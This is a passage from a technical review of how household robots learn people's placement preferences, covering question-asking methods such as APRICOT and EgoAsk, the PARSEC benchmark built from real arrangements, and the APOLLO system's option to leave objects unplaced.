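The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To estimate $P(o \mid q, \theta_i)$, the system has a language model play an owner with preference $\theta_i$ and answer the question. It subtracts the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and converts the difference $x$ into a probability with $1/(1 + e^{-x})$. A difference of 2.2, for example, gives a 90% chance of "yes".

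The system then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q} \; H[P(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_o\, H[P(\theta \mid q, o)].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. $\mathbb{E}_o$ averages over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The paper also writes this average as a sum but omits the probabilities $P(\theta_i)$ from the weights. That looks like a slip, so the example below includes them.

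Take the owner of the four garments, and suppose there are only two candidates, the light-and-dark rule and the dark-shirts rule, each with probability 0.5. The question is "Should black socks go in the closet?" Suppose an owner with the light-and-dark rule would say yes 90% of the time, and one with the dark-shirts rule 10% of the time. If the answer is yes, the probability of the light-and-dark rule becomes

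$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

If the answer is no, it falls to 0.1. Either way, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, so the question provides 0.53 bits of information. Asking "Should a beige shirt go in the drawer?" provides none, because both rules predict the same answer.

Unlike the collaborative-filtering robot, APRICOT chooses again after every answer.

### Stopping before the robot is sure

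The robot doesn't need to know the owner's exact rule if every remaining candidate leads to the same placements. APRICOT therefore makes one plan $\xi$ for each candidate and calculates how much worse that plan would be under each of the other candidates:

$$\text{disadvantage}(\xi, \theta_i) = \max_{\xi'} R(\xi', \theta_i) - R(\xi, \theta_i),$$

where $R$ is the share of placements that satisfy the preference. It stops asking when some plan has an average disadvantage of at most 0.07, weighted by the candidates' current probabilities.

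Suppose the robot has to put away black socks, navy socks, a white shirt and a beige shirt. The two rules disagree about both pairs of socks, so each rule's plan has a disadvantage of 0.5 under the other rule. Before the question, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the robot asks. If the owner says yes, the average for the light-and-dark plan falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the robot stops asking. If it had only the two shirts to put away, it would not ask, because the rules agree about them.

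This saves the owner some trouble, but the threshold is fairly loose. Suppose a plan for six groceries fits four of the five candidate preferences, but two of its six placements conflict with the fifth, which is the owner's real preference. The average disadvantage is 1/5 × 2/6 = 0.067, so the robot goes ahead without asking and puts a third of the groceries in the wrong place.

### When the pineapple doesn't fit

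Even when a robot has learned an owner's preference correctly, the shelf may not have room for everything the owner wants there. APRICOT first uses a language model to write a plan in words, such as "top shelf" for an item. It then searches for exact positions where each item won't collide with the fridge or anything in it. If it can't find room for everything, it has the language model write another plan using information about which objects didn't fit, up to four times.

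In one example, the first plan put a pineapple and a red bell pepper on the left of the bottom shelf, which had room for only one of them. The model moved the pepper to the right of the top shelf, which the preference also allowed.

That worked because the preference was flexible. With a stricter owner, the robot would have to break part of the preference, and APRICOT looks for the plan that satisfies the largest share of placements. It counts every item equally, so it treats moving the baby's milk as no worse than moving a lemon. It asks the owner about differences between candidates, so the owner has no say in which item should move.

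On the most crowded fridges in the robot trials, 96% of objects got a collision-free position and 89% satisfied the preference. Wang and colleagues measured the 89% against the preference APRICOT had learned, so a robot that had learned the wrong preference could still score 100%.

### A hundred tests with simulated owners

To test the questions, the researchers generated 50 preferences and 100 test cases. Some preferences gave each category of food a specific place, while others had exceptions or conditions. In each case, the system saw two demonstrations with four groceries each and then had to place six more. A language model with the true preference in its prompt answered the questions instead of a person.

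A learned preference counted as correct only if its plan satisfied the true preference for every object. This is much stricter than placement accuracy, so the scores below aren't comparable with TidyBot's 91.2%. The question counts for the two middle methods were calculated from the percentage savings in the paper.

| Method | Preferences learned correctly | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the demonstrations, as in TidyBot | 35% | 0 |
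| Language model runs the whole conversation | 39% | about 7.7 |
| Language model chooses among candidates | 43% | about 4.0 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

The third method had the same candidates as APRICOT, so the 15-point difference comes from how the two choose questions, interpret answers and decide to stop. In one case, the third method's language model misread a "no" and chose the wrong candidate.

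APRICOT asks an average of 2.15 questions. Picking one of five equally likely candidates with certainty takes at least 2.4 yes-or-no questions on average, but APRICOT can ask fewer because it stops once a single plan is good enough.

APRICOT still failed in 42 cases. In 11 of them, none of the candidate preferences fully captured the true one. In nine, the simulated owner answered a question incorrectly. In eight, the language model and the dataset disagreed about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable. The other 14 failures came from mistakes in predicting answers, scoring plans or reading the demonstrations.

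Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered the questions in 2024, but disagreements about tomatoes would remain because owners also disagree about them.

When the researchers lowered the stopping threshold, APRICOT asked more questions, but its accuracy on the more complex preferences fell. They attribute this to wrong answers from the language models, since each extra question gave them another chance to make a mistake. A tired owner could also give wrong answers and cause the same problem.

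The robot trials covered nine scenarios, again with generated preferences. The paper's individual results show that APRICOT learned six preferences correctly, although the overall figure of 56% would mean five. The number of questions it asked was evidently a poor guide to whether it had learned the preference. It asked none in five of the scenarios and got two of those wrong, and it also failed in the scenario where it asked the most questions, five.

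### Questions while tidying

*EgoAsk* takes a different approach to choosing questions. The owner wears smart glasses, and the robot asks about whatever the owner is handling. A language model lists personal facts that could change what the robot does with the object later, such as who owns a cup or where it belongs. The system drops the facts it already has and scores each of the others as

$$V = R \times U,$$

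where $R$ is how relevant the fact is to what the owner is doing and $U$ is how useful it would be to the robot, each from 0 to 2. While someone drinks from a cup, its usual drink might score 2 × 2 = 4. Its place in the cupboard might score 0 × 2 = 0, and the robot would save that question for another time.

These questions are open-ended, so the owner can give an answer that no program produced. But the system stores each answer as a fact about one object, so the robot can't work out where to put a new cup from the red cup's place alone.

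Hu, Zuo and colleagues tested this with 18 people aged 19 to 33 in a laboratory furnished like a home. Each person tidied five objects in each of three rounds, pretending the objects were their own. In one round they decided what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked its questions after they had finished and moved away from the table. In the third, it asked while they tidied. The robot could ask up to three questions per object. Participants then rated the burden from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

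| Average rating | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions while tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

The questions clearly spared people from working out what the robot needed to learn. One participant said they would hardly have mentioned an object's use or usual place unless asked. But overall workload was about the same in all three rounds. Questions during tidying seemed to interrupt people more, although those differences could be due to chance.

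Eleven people preferred questions while tidying, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to decide for themselves. Some of the interruption was probably avoidable, since one participant was handling other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Another found it easier to explain the whole arrangement after finishing it, which could matter for preferences about which objects belong together.

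The researchers didn't measure whether what the robot learned was correct or complete. People may enjoy answering questions even when the robot learns the wrong thing from their answers. One participant heard the robot confirm that it had remembered an answer but couldn't tell what it had remembered.

### Correcting a robot by voice

In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), people corrected a robot's placement instead of answering questions. A robot arm put an object into a box that already held two others. The participant then said what to change, either to a human expert who took over the arm or to a voice agent. The researchers then rearranged the other two objects, and the robot tried to apply the same preference to the new layout.

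Twelve people tried both ways on three tasks: using a soft object to protect a fragile one from a heavy one, packing tightly or loosely, and grouping related objects. The voice agent matched keywords such as "tightly" to fixed actions instead of using a language model, and participants had a card with the commands it accepted.

Immediately after the correction, the voice agent's packing was equivalent to the expert's for tightness and grouping, within a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study couldn't establish equivalence for protection. Eight participants found the two equally easy to use, but five considered the expert more reliable, while three considered the voice agent more reliable.

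After the rearrangement, grouping got significantly worse with the voice agent. The score for grouping is

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{related}}}{d_{\text{related}} + d_{\text{unrelated}}},$$

where the two distances run from the new object to the related and unrelated ones. Kotapati and colleagues point out that the robot had stored a direction and a distance, which may not preserve the idea that two things belong together. Suppose it learned to put the object 6 cm to the right of its partner, with the unrelated object 18 cm away. The score is 0.75. If the unrelated object moves to 6 cm away on the other side, the same placement scores 0.5. The robot has followed the instruction, but the object no longer looks as if it belongs to either neighbour.

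The study also graded personal preferences against a shared task definition. Its tightness score rises as the area of the triangle formed by the three objects shrinks, so a participant who asked for loose packing could get it and still receive a low score. Three objects in a straight line get the top score however far apart they are. The equivalence results therefore show that both methods met the researchers' criteria about equally well in two tasks, but they don't directly show whether participants got what they wanted.

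### How many questions are too many

Asking more questions can help a robot, but each extra question may help less. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated breakfasts, with language models playing users who wanted things like dairy-free milk. For users not seen in training, a model that never asked questions satisfied 28.6% of the relevant preferences. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 42.9% and asked 9.5 questions per breakfast. A model that asked before every action satisfied 50.8% but asked 22.4 questions per breakfast.

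Some of those extra questions were unnecessary, such as whether the stove was on medium heat, which the model could have checked without asking. Even a model with all the preferences in its prompt satisfied only 65.5% of them, because it sometimes left out steps, a problem that more questions can't fix.

Giving the robot a fixed list of occasions for asking is simpler, but the questions could become tiresome. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), the prompt for a home robot requires it to ask a question whenever a task involves words such as "favorite" or "my". If the robot followed this rule literally, it would ask a question every time its owner said "put away my things".

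Wording questions better may reduce the owner's burden more than asking fewer of them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people chose between pairs of robot-arm movements. When the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, such as its distance from a person, participants reported less workload and the robot learned the intended preference better. A tidying robot could similarly say that it doesn't know whether a garment's colour or type matters.

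Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature, though, because they wanted to balance several.

### When answers and habits disagree

An owner who says that dark clothes go in the closet may have put black socks in the drawer during the demonstration because the closet was full. APRICOT would reject the owner's rule before asking any questions, since every candidate rule has to fit every demonstration. The owner's later answers could only change the probabilities of the remaining rules.

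Merker and colleagues' system detects which features a person demonstrated poorly, discards what it learned about them, and relies on the person's answers instead. In simulations, this improved results by 13.0% over a standard method after five questions. But when the system wrongly flagged a feature the person had taught well, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

Neither method settles what a robot should do when an owner sincerely gives one answer but habitually does something else. Someone may say that letters belong in the study but leave them on the kitchen table every day. They might want the robot to move the letters to the study or leave them on the table. Hu and colleagues suggest that a robot should check whether an answer describes one occasion or a lasting habit, which would help with the socks but not necessarily with the letters.

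It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in real homes. Merker and colleagues gave the participants in their study goals to follow, so the participants' answers couldn't contradict their own habits, and APRICOT's simulated owners had no habits.

### The beige shirt

Asking questions can't lead APRICOT to a preference that isn't among its candidates. Suppose the owner's real rule is "yellow and white things in the drawer, the rest in the closet", but APRICOT has only the light-and-dark and dark-shirts rules. The owner says that black socks go in the closet. The probability of the light-and-dark rule rises to 90%, and the robot puts the beige shirt in the drawer, though the owner wants it in the closet.

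The 90% is misleading because the update only compares the candidates with each other and leaves no probability for a rule that isn't on the list. *APRICOT* proves a limit on how bad a final plan can be, but the proof also assumes that one candidate is equivalent to the true preference, which wasn't the case in at least 11 of the 100 tests.

A question about the beige shirt would expose the mistake, but both candidates put that shirt in the drawer, so the selection rule gives the question a value of zero. The method avoids questions on which all its candidates agree, even though the answers could show that they are all wrong.

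The owner may not notice what the robot has failed to ask about either. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) examines how people use a robot's questions to infer what it has already learned. Someone who hears questions only about socks could reasonably assume that the robot understands shirts. In *EgoAsk*, one participant couldn't tell whether the robot hadn't asked about certain facts because it didn't need them or because it had missed them.

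Wang and colleagues plan to let the system add candidates as answers come in. It would also need to occasionally ask a question even when every candidate predicts the same answer. If the owner then contradicted them by saying that the beige shirt belongs in the closet, the robot would have a good reason to look for another rule.

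## Testing on real people's arrangements: the PARSEC benchmark

Every simulated owner in the tests of *APRICOT* had a definite preference, because a program had written it using food categories such as fruit and vegetables. TidyBot's 96 households also existed only as written descriptions. Real people may never have settled on a rule for their shelves, so Ramachandruni and Chernova built PARSEC, a benchmark made from the arrangements of 72 people, and ran most of the earlier systems on it.

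### Six arrangements from each person

The researchers hired 75 workers through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and dropped three who failed attention checks. Each worker used one of 15 environments, so about five people worked on each. The environments were kitchen pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, bedroom dressers and display shelves. Each worker arranged six sets of objects, one set at a time, which produced 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object. The sets mixed things that suited the environment with random household objects, and workers placed only the ones they considered relevant.

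To make a test example, a program takes one of a person's six arrangements as the target and gives the robot the other five as past arrangements. It then removes some or all of the objects from the target, and the robot has to put them back where the person had them. The objects that remain are the current scene, which can be empty or hold a dozen objects.

Removing different objects each time gives about 110,000 examples. The scored tests use 3,507, according to Collin and Ayub, or about eight per target. Examples that share a target are also very similar, so PARSEC is better thought of as a test on 72 people than on 110,000 situations.

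The environments have three kinds of layout: identical shelves in a single column, identical shelves in a grid, and a mix of different receptacles, like a fridge with shelves, door racks and drawers. With identical shelves, people cared more about which objects went together than about the exact shelf. Someone might keep all the mugs together but use the left and right shelves interchangeably. With mixed receptacles, people tended to give objects specific places.

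The workers weren't arranging their own belongings in their own homes. Someone who has kept the coffee in the same cupboard for ten years may be more consistent than a worker seeing a cupboard for the first time, so PARSEC may exaggerate how much people vary.

### Five real users and two invented ones

For one fridge, Ramachandruni and Chernova compared five real users with two invented ones. The invented users followed rules like those in TidyBot's benchmark, such as putting produce on the middle shelf and soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf. The researchers used WordNet, the hand-built dictionary of linked words, to measure how similar the arrangements were.

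A real user's arrangements were less alike than an invented user's. The similarity between different users also varied more among real people than among invented ones. The comparison is small and uses rules the researchers wrote themselves, but the result fits the idea that people have flexible preferences.

Rules make a benchmark easier because they make a perfect score possible. If an invented user always puts soda cans on the top door shelf, a robot that discovers this rule will place every can correctly. Suppose a real person puts them there 60% of the time and on the middle shelf 40% of the time, for no reason that the robot can observe. The robot's best strategy is to choose the door shelf every time, and it will still be wrong 40% of the time. In general, the best average accuracy that any method can reach for object $x$ is

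$$\max_s \; p(s \mid x, \text{past arrangements}, \text{current scene}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person chooses receptacle $s$. With a fully specified rule this is 1. With real people it can be much lower, and nobody knows by how much.

Rules also make it easier to predict where unseen objects go. A rule about produce is applied to both the examples and the test objects, so the melon always goes where the apples go. A real person might put the melon elsewhere because it doesn't fit on that shelf or because they think of melons differently.

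### From 99% of scenes to 37% of objects

An earlier system, *ConSOR*, shows how high scores can get when a program makes the arrangements. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023) generated about 8,000 scenes using four schemes. One groups objects by what they are, another by which department of a shop sells them, and a third by how people handle them. The fourth puts one of everything in each box, as when packing lunches. ConSOR is given no past arrangements and has to work out which scheme applies from the objects already in place.

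ConSOR starts with an embedding of each object's name from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and adds numbers that indicate which receptacle the object is in. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, then adjusts each object's embedding according to everything else in the scene. In training, the researchers took an object $a$, an object $p$ that belongs in the same receptacle and an object $n$ that belongs in another. The standard penalty for such a triplet is

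$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.2 and distances of 0.4 to $p$ and 0.5 to $n$, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once $p$ is closer than $n$ by at least the margin. To place an object, ConSOR averages the embeddings in each receptacle and picks the receptacle whose average points in the most similar direction.

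Small clues can decide the result. In one pair of scenes, a pot shared a box with either a pen or a cloth, and only that difference showed whether to sort by shop department or by handling.

The table shows how often each method got an entire scene right, with no object out of place.

| Scheme | ConSOR | Collaborative filtering | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What objects are | 99% | 89% | 36% |
| Shop department | 99% | 93% | 41% |
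| How people handle them | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| One of everything | 100% | 0% | 4% |

Collaborative filtering did well on the first three schemes, though the researchers told it which scheme to use. It failed completely on the last because ratings of pairs can't easily express that each box needs one plate, one spoon and one lettuce. ConSOR still got between 91% and 100% of scenes right with ten kinds of object missing from its training data.

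On PARSEC, ConSOR placed only 37% of individual objects correctly, and collaborative filtering 28%. Getting one object right is much easier than getting a whole scene right, so the drop from the earlier benchmark is larger than it looks. Testing on real people's arrangements explains only part of it. PARSEC also has 93 kinds of object instead of 38, less training data, and some empty scenes, which give ConSOR no information about the user.

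### Two ways to count mistakes

Ramachandruni and Chernova measure errors in two ways besides placement accuracy. Scene edit distance, which they took from the *ConSOR* paper, is the smallest number of objects someone would have to move to turn the robot's arrangement into the user's. The number of incorrectly grouped objects is the smallest number someone would have to move to group the objects as the user did, regardless of which shelf each group is on.

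Let $G_s$ be the set of objects that the user put in receptacle $s$, $P_s$ the set that the robot put there, and $n$ the total number of objects. The two measures can then be written as

$$\text{edit distance} = n - \sum_s |P_s \cap G_s|, \qquad \text{grouping errors} = n - \max_\pi \sum_s |P_s \cap G_{\pi(s)}|,$$

where the vertical bars count the objects two sets have in common, and $\pi$ is any way of swapping the receptacles' labels. Here is a small pantry with two possible robots.

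| Shelf | User | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | coffee, tea | pasta, rice | coffee, tea |
| Middle | pasta, rice | coffee, tea | pasta, soup |
| Bottom | soup, beans | soup, beans | rice, beans |
| **Scene edit distance** | | 4 | 2 |
| **Grouping errors** | | 0 | 2 |
| **Placement accuracy** | | 33% | 67% |

Robot A kept every pair together but swapped two shelves. Robot B put the coffee and tea in the right place but split up the other two pairs. B scores twice as high as A on placement accuracy. If the user only wants similar things together, A's arrangement is perfect. If the user keeps coffee on the top shelf so that a child can't reach it, A has made a real mistake. The finished arrangement doesn't show which is true.

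In sparsely filled scenes, every system tested on PARSEC had fewer grouping errors than its edit distance. The researchers conclude that the systems are better at grouping similar objects than at choosing the right surface. They may well be right, but grouping errors can never exceed the edit distance, because the moves that reproduce the user's arrangement also reproduce its groups. If a robot places two objects at random on two empty shelves, and the user had both on the top one, its edit distance averages 1 and its grouping errors average 0.5, even though it has no skill at grouping. A comparison with random placement would show how much of the gap comes from skill.

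The two measures converge once a scene contains about eight objects. By then most shelves have something on them, so a robot that correctly groups the tea with the coffee also picks the right shelf.

### Keeping several places for the peanut butter

Ramachandruni and Chernova also built their own system, ContextSortLM, for users who put the same object in different places. Like TidyBot, it has a language model write rules from examples, but with a separate set of rules for each of the five past arrangements.

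These rules can contradict each other, as they would for the jar of peanut butter that turns up on different shelves. ContextSortLM calls the language model again to merge the rules into JSON, a plain-text format for labelled lists. A simplified entry could be `"peanut butter": ["lower shelf", "upper shelf"]`. The list can hold both places, whereas a one-sentence summary may drop one or turn both into something vague, like "food goes on the shelves".

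The software then writes the current scene as a short program of pick-and-place commands, adds the merged preferences, and has the language model complete the program with commands for the remaining objects. If the bread is already on the lower shelf one day and the upper shelf another, the model can put the peanut butter with it each time without breaking any rule.

### Seven methods on the same shelves

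The researchers ran two experiments to test how well each method adapted to new people. In one, the trained systems had learned from other people's arrangements of the same environments. In the other, the researchers left one whole kind of layout, such as all the grids, out of the training and tested the systems on it. The three methods that use a language model had no training on PARSEC, so their scores are the same in both experiments.

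The researchers changed two of the earlier systems. TidyBot works from a single set of examples, so they gave it one of the five past arrangements, chosen at random. APRICOT couldn't ask questions, so it wrote one description of the user's preference from all five.

| Method | Column | Grid | Mixed | Average, known environments | Average, new kinds of layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 54% | 57% | 65% | 59% | 59% |
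| APRICOT without questions | 50% | 50% | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| TidyBot variant | 46% | 40% | 46% | 44% | 44% |
| ConSOR | 36% | 41% | 35% | 37% | 31% |
| Collaborative filtering (Abdo) | 30% | 33% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| NeatNet | 28% | 25% | 29% | 28% | – |
| Collaborative filtering (Brawner and Littman) | 23% | 22% | 23% | 23% | – |

The middle three columns give the results for known environments. The dashes mark methods that can't be used in an environment they weren't trained on.

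All three language-model methods did better than the systems trained on PARSEC. The researchers credit the common sense that language models learn from text, which seems right. But unlike TidyBot's benchmark, the table has no score for common sense alone, so we can't tell how much of the 59% comes from the user's own examples and how much from knowing where most people keep things. The scores also combine seen and unseen objects, so they don't show how much accuracy a method loses when an object is new.

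The researchers also conclude that a robot should use both past arrangements and the current scene, as the two best methods do. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because those two methods also saw all five past arrangements, while the TidyBot variant saw only one. Some of their advantage could come from the extra examples rather than the current scene. Brawner and Littman's method came last even though it also uses both sources.

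### How each method goes wrong

The TidyBot variant fits one past arrangement too closely. If the peanut butter was on the upper shelf in that arrangement, the variant writes a rule about the upper shelf without using the arrangements from other days. It also ignores the current scene, so it can put the rice on a different shelf from a packet of rice that is already there.

APRICOT without questions has the opposite problem. It puts too many things together because it turns five arrangements into one description, which tends to be too general. This hurt its performance most in environments with mixed receptacles, where it scored 56% and ContextSortLM scored 65%. These environments usually have more surfaces and fewer objects on each, so a rule that gathers all the snacks in one place is more likely to be wrong. Asking questions might have corrected such a rule.

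ConSOR doesn't use past arrangements, so in an empty environment it has no evidence of the person's preferences. With many objects in place, it misplaced about as many as the TidyBot variant did. It also ignores the type of receptacle, treating a vegetable drawer and a door rack only as two groups of objects. This may be why it lost the most accuracy, from 35% to 27%, when it had not trained on mixed receptacles. Part of that loss may also come from the smaller training set, which fell from about 2,800 examples to about 2,300 when a layout was left out.

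Collaborative filtering scored 28% in both experiments. The researchers take this as a sign that past arrangements help more than the current scene in new environments, though they say more experiments are needed. A method that has learned so little about the environment is also less affected when the environment changes. NeatNet and Brawner and Littman's method were at a further disadvantage because they learned each environment separately. With about five people per environment and one held back for testing, they had roughly 24 arrangements to learn from for each one.

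ContextSortLM had the lowest average edit distance in both empty and full scenes, but its results varied a lot in crowded ones. The researchers found that in crowded scenes it relied too much on its merged preferences and sometimes grouped dissimilar objects. A crowded scene already shows fairly clearly what the user wants, so the robot would often do better to follow the current arrangement than the preferences it merged from earlier ones.

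Stray objects are a harder problem. If a coffee mug ends up in the fridge once, ContextSortLM may treat the fridge as one of the places where mugs belong, because it allows several places for an object. The mug in the fridge and the peanut butter on its other shelf look the same in the data, since both turned up somewhere unusual. With only five past arrangements, the robot can't tell a mistake from a second choice by counting. It could use the common-sense rule that mugs don't need cooling, but that would also overrule someone who likes a cold glass for beer.

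For crowded scenes, the researchers suggest combining a language model with a small trained network. In 2026, a system of this kind by Collin and Ayub scored 61% on the same test, only slightly more than ContextSortLM. All three language-model methods in the table used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so these scores don't measure what a current model could do.

### Why 44% and 91.2% measure different things

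TidyBot placed 91.2% of unseen objects correctly on its own benchmark and 44% on PARSEC, even though the PARSEC version had a newer language model. Several other things also changed between the two tests, so the lower score alone doesn't show that the method fails with real people.

One difference between the benchmarks is the examples they provide. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, every receptacle comes with two example objects, which the researchers chose to fit a pattern. On PARSEC, the TidyBot variant got one random arrangement of whatever objects were in that set. Some shelves may have been empty, and nobody had made sure that the objects on the others illustrated a rule.

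APRICOT's score without questions gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. That method also relies essentially on a written summary of the user's examples, but it used all five arrangements and the current scene, and it scored 53%. So seeing more probably accounts for about nine of the 47 points between TidyBot's two scores, and most of the difference must have other causes.

The objects and receptacles differ too. General knowledge can help a language model choose between a drawer and a closet, but it is almost no help in choosing between the top-left and top-right shelves of the same cabinet, because mugs, for example, don't generally belong on one side.

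Both benchmarks count only one receptacle per object as correct. In TidyBot's benchmark, the rule behind each scenario allows only one, but a PARSEC user might have been equally happy with two or three, and the benchmark records only the one they used that time. Suppose someone always keeps their mugs together but picks the left or right shelf by chance. Given an empty cabinet, a robot that has learned this habit will put all the mugs on the recorded shelf only half the time. Its average accuracy for mugs will be 50%, even though it never makes a grouping error.

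So the 44% is a poor estimate of how often TidyBot would annoy its owner, and the 91.2% probably errs in the other direction. PARSEC scores are easier to compare with each other because every method had to predict the same choices.

### What 108 strangers accepted

To check whether their scores matched human judgement, Ramachandruni and Chernova hired 108 online raters and assigned three to each of 36 examples, drawn from 14 users. Each rater studied the user's past arrangements, wrote a summary of them, and then saw how four methods had finished the same scene. The rater marked every result that perfectly matched the user's preferences and ranked all four. The researchers used the written summaries to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

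| Raters who found a perfect match | Column | Grid | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| APRICOT without questions | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot variant | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| ConSOR | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None of the four | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

In the column and grid layouts, raters approved of APRICOT slightly more often than ContextSortLM, although its placement accuracy was lower. The percentages fit groups of 42, 37 and 28 raters, so each of these differences is only two people. The difference is much clearer for mixed receptacles, where 17 of 28 raters approved of ContextSortLM and only two approved of APRICOT. The researchers write that the two methods that use both sources of information beat the other two in all three layouts, but their table contradicts this, because APRICOT came last with mixed receptacles.

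The rankings showed few significant differences. ContextSortLM ranked significantly better than the TidyBot variant in the column layout and better than APRICOT with mixed receptacles. In the grid layout, no method ranked significantly better than any other. The researchers take this as a sign that people tolerate reasonable variations in placement. Another possible explanation is that groups of 28 to 42 people are too small to reveal moderate differences, especially after the researchers rightly corrected for comparing six pairs of methods.

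The raters accepted most variations but objected when irrelevant things took up places with an obvious purpose, such as the vegetable drawer or the top shelf of the fridge, or an easily reached place like the bottom shelf of a cabinet. They evidently considered some misplacements worse than others, but placement accuracy counts a tin on the wrong one of two identical shelves the same as a tin in the vegetable drawer.

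Between 4% and 27% of raters, depending on the layout, thought that none of the four results was fully right. The 27% was for grids, where a robot has to interpret positions in two directions. Some of these raters wrote that they couldn't tell the user's preferences from the past arrangements. A robot can hardly be expected to find a pattern that a person can't, so asking the user may be the only way to learn what they prefer.

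All these judgements have the same weakness as those in TidyBot's study, since the raters don't have to live with the result. The researchers also chose only examples in which all four methods gave different answers, which leaves out the easy scenes where the methods agreed.

### When several answers are right

Exact match is probably too strict a standard for flexible people. If errors were independent, a method that gets 59% of objects right would place four objects all correctly only about $0.59^4$, or 12%, of the time. Yet 38% to 61% of raters said that ContextSortLM's whole arrangement matched the user's preferences perfectly. The comparison is rough because errors tend to occur together, the rated scenes were specially selected, and raters may overlook things. Still, many placements PARSEC counts as wrong were apparently fine.

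Exact match also favours a robot that always picks a person's most common location over one that copies how often the person uses each location. For the person who puts soda cans on the top door shelf 60% of the time, a robot that always picks that shelf scores 60%, while one that picks it 60% of the time and the other place 40% of the time scores $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%. Someone who likes both places equally would accept either robot's choices.

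One alternative is to have users mark every place they would accept for an object. The score would then be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat s(x) \in V(x)\bigr],$$

where $\hat s(x)$ is the robot's choice for object $x$ and $V(x)$ is the user's list of acceptable places. Kapelyukh and colleagues did something similar when they let people name other acceptable positions for their cutlery. It works well if the user's choices for different objects are independent of each other. It breaks down for someone who wants all the mugs on the left or all on the right, because each mug's list contains both shelves. A robot that splits the mugs between them would score 100%, though the user would dislike the result. Catching this requires a judgement of the whole arrangement, ideally by the person who made the others.

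A looser standard can also hide failures. If raters accept nearly everything, a benchmark can't distinguish a robot that has learned about this user from one that just puts food in sensible places. Exact match, edit distance and grouping errors together at least show what kinds of mistakes a robot makes, even if none of these measures corresponds to what bothers the user.

It would help to know how consistently people arrange things themselves. The researchers could have some workers arrange the same objects in the same cupboard twice, a week apart, and calculate the placement accuracy of one arrangement against the other. If people put only 65% of the objects back in the same place, a robot that scores 59% is already close to the limit of what exact match can measure. If they put 95% back in the same place, their preferences are much stricter than they look, and the robot still has a lot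 to learn about them.

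## Deciding not to place an object: APOLLO and the APOR benchmark

The people who filled PARSEC's cupboards left out objects they considered irrelevant. But Ramachandruni and Chernova score a robot only on objects that the person put somewhere, so the robot never has to deal with, say, a hammer that the person left out of a bathroom cabinet.

Collin and Ayub point out that earlier systems assume every object belongs somewhere in the furniture at hand. A robot built on that assumption will find a shelf for the hammer. They therefore add one option to the set of receptacles $\mathcal{S}$:

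$$\mathcal{S}^+ = \mathcal{S} \cup \{\text{unplaced}\}.$$

If an owner wants a hammer left out, the correct answer is "unplaced" rather than any shelf. The APOLLO system can choose this answer, and the APOR benchmark includes simulated owners who leave objects out on purpose.

### A hammer in the bathroom

"Unplaced" only means that the hammer doesn't belong in this room's furniture. The robot still has to take it somewhere, and APOR doesn't test that step. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) tests it with a tidying task, in which the robot returns belongings to their places, sorts waste into the right bins and leaves alone anything already in place. However, the robot reads these locations from a "household memory", so it doesn't have to learn them.

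Other researchers use "abstention" to mean declining an instruction. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that plan a robot's actions would abstain when, for example, someone asked for a rubber duck and the picture didn't show one. The best model abstained on only 39.0% of 6,069 instructions. Better prompts raised one robotics model's abstention rate from 16.5% to 93.6%. But all of these instructions called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

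### A small model for one owner in one room

The main part of APOLLO is a small neural network called the personalized embedding model (PEM). Collin and Ayub train a separate copy for each user in each environment, using only that user's five past arrangements there. A program removes up to six objects at a time from these arrangements, and the network learns to predict where they were.

PEM learns an embedding of 32 numbers for each object and each receptacle, and treats "unplaced" as another receptacle. When it has to place something, it first describes each receptacle $s$ as

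$$v_s = E_s + c_s + \alpha_s g.$$

Here $E_s$ is the receptacle's own embedding, and $c_s$ is the average embedding of the objects already there, so a shelf of tea gets a different description from a shelf of tins. $g$ summarises the whole scene by averaging over the receptacles, with a learned embedding standing in for each empty one. PEM uses $g$ and another learned list of numbers to compute the weight $\alpha_s$, between 0 and 1, which sets how much $g$ matters for this receptacle.

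The score for putting object $x$ in receptacle $s$ is

$$\text{score}(x, s) = E_x \cdot v_s + b_s,$$

where $b_s$ is a learned bias that can favour the receptacles this owner uses most. PEM then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that NeatNet uses for its weights. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities:

$$m(x) = p_1(x) - p_2(x).$$

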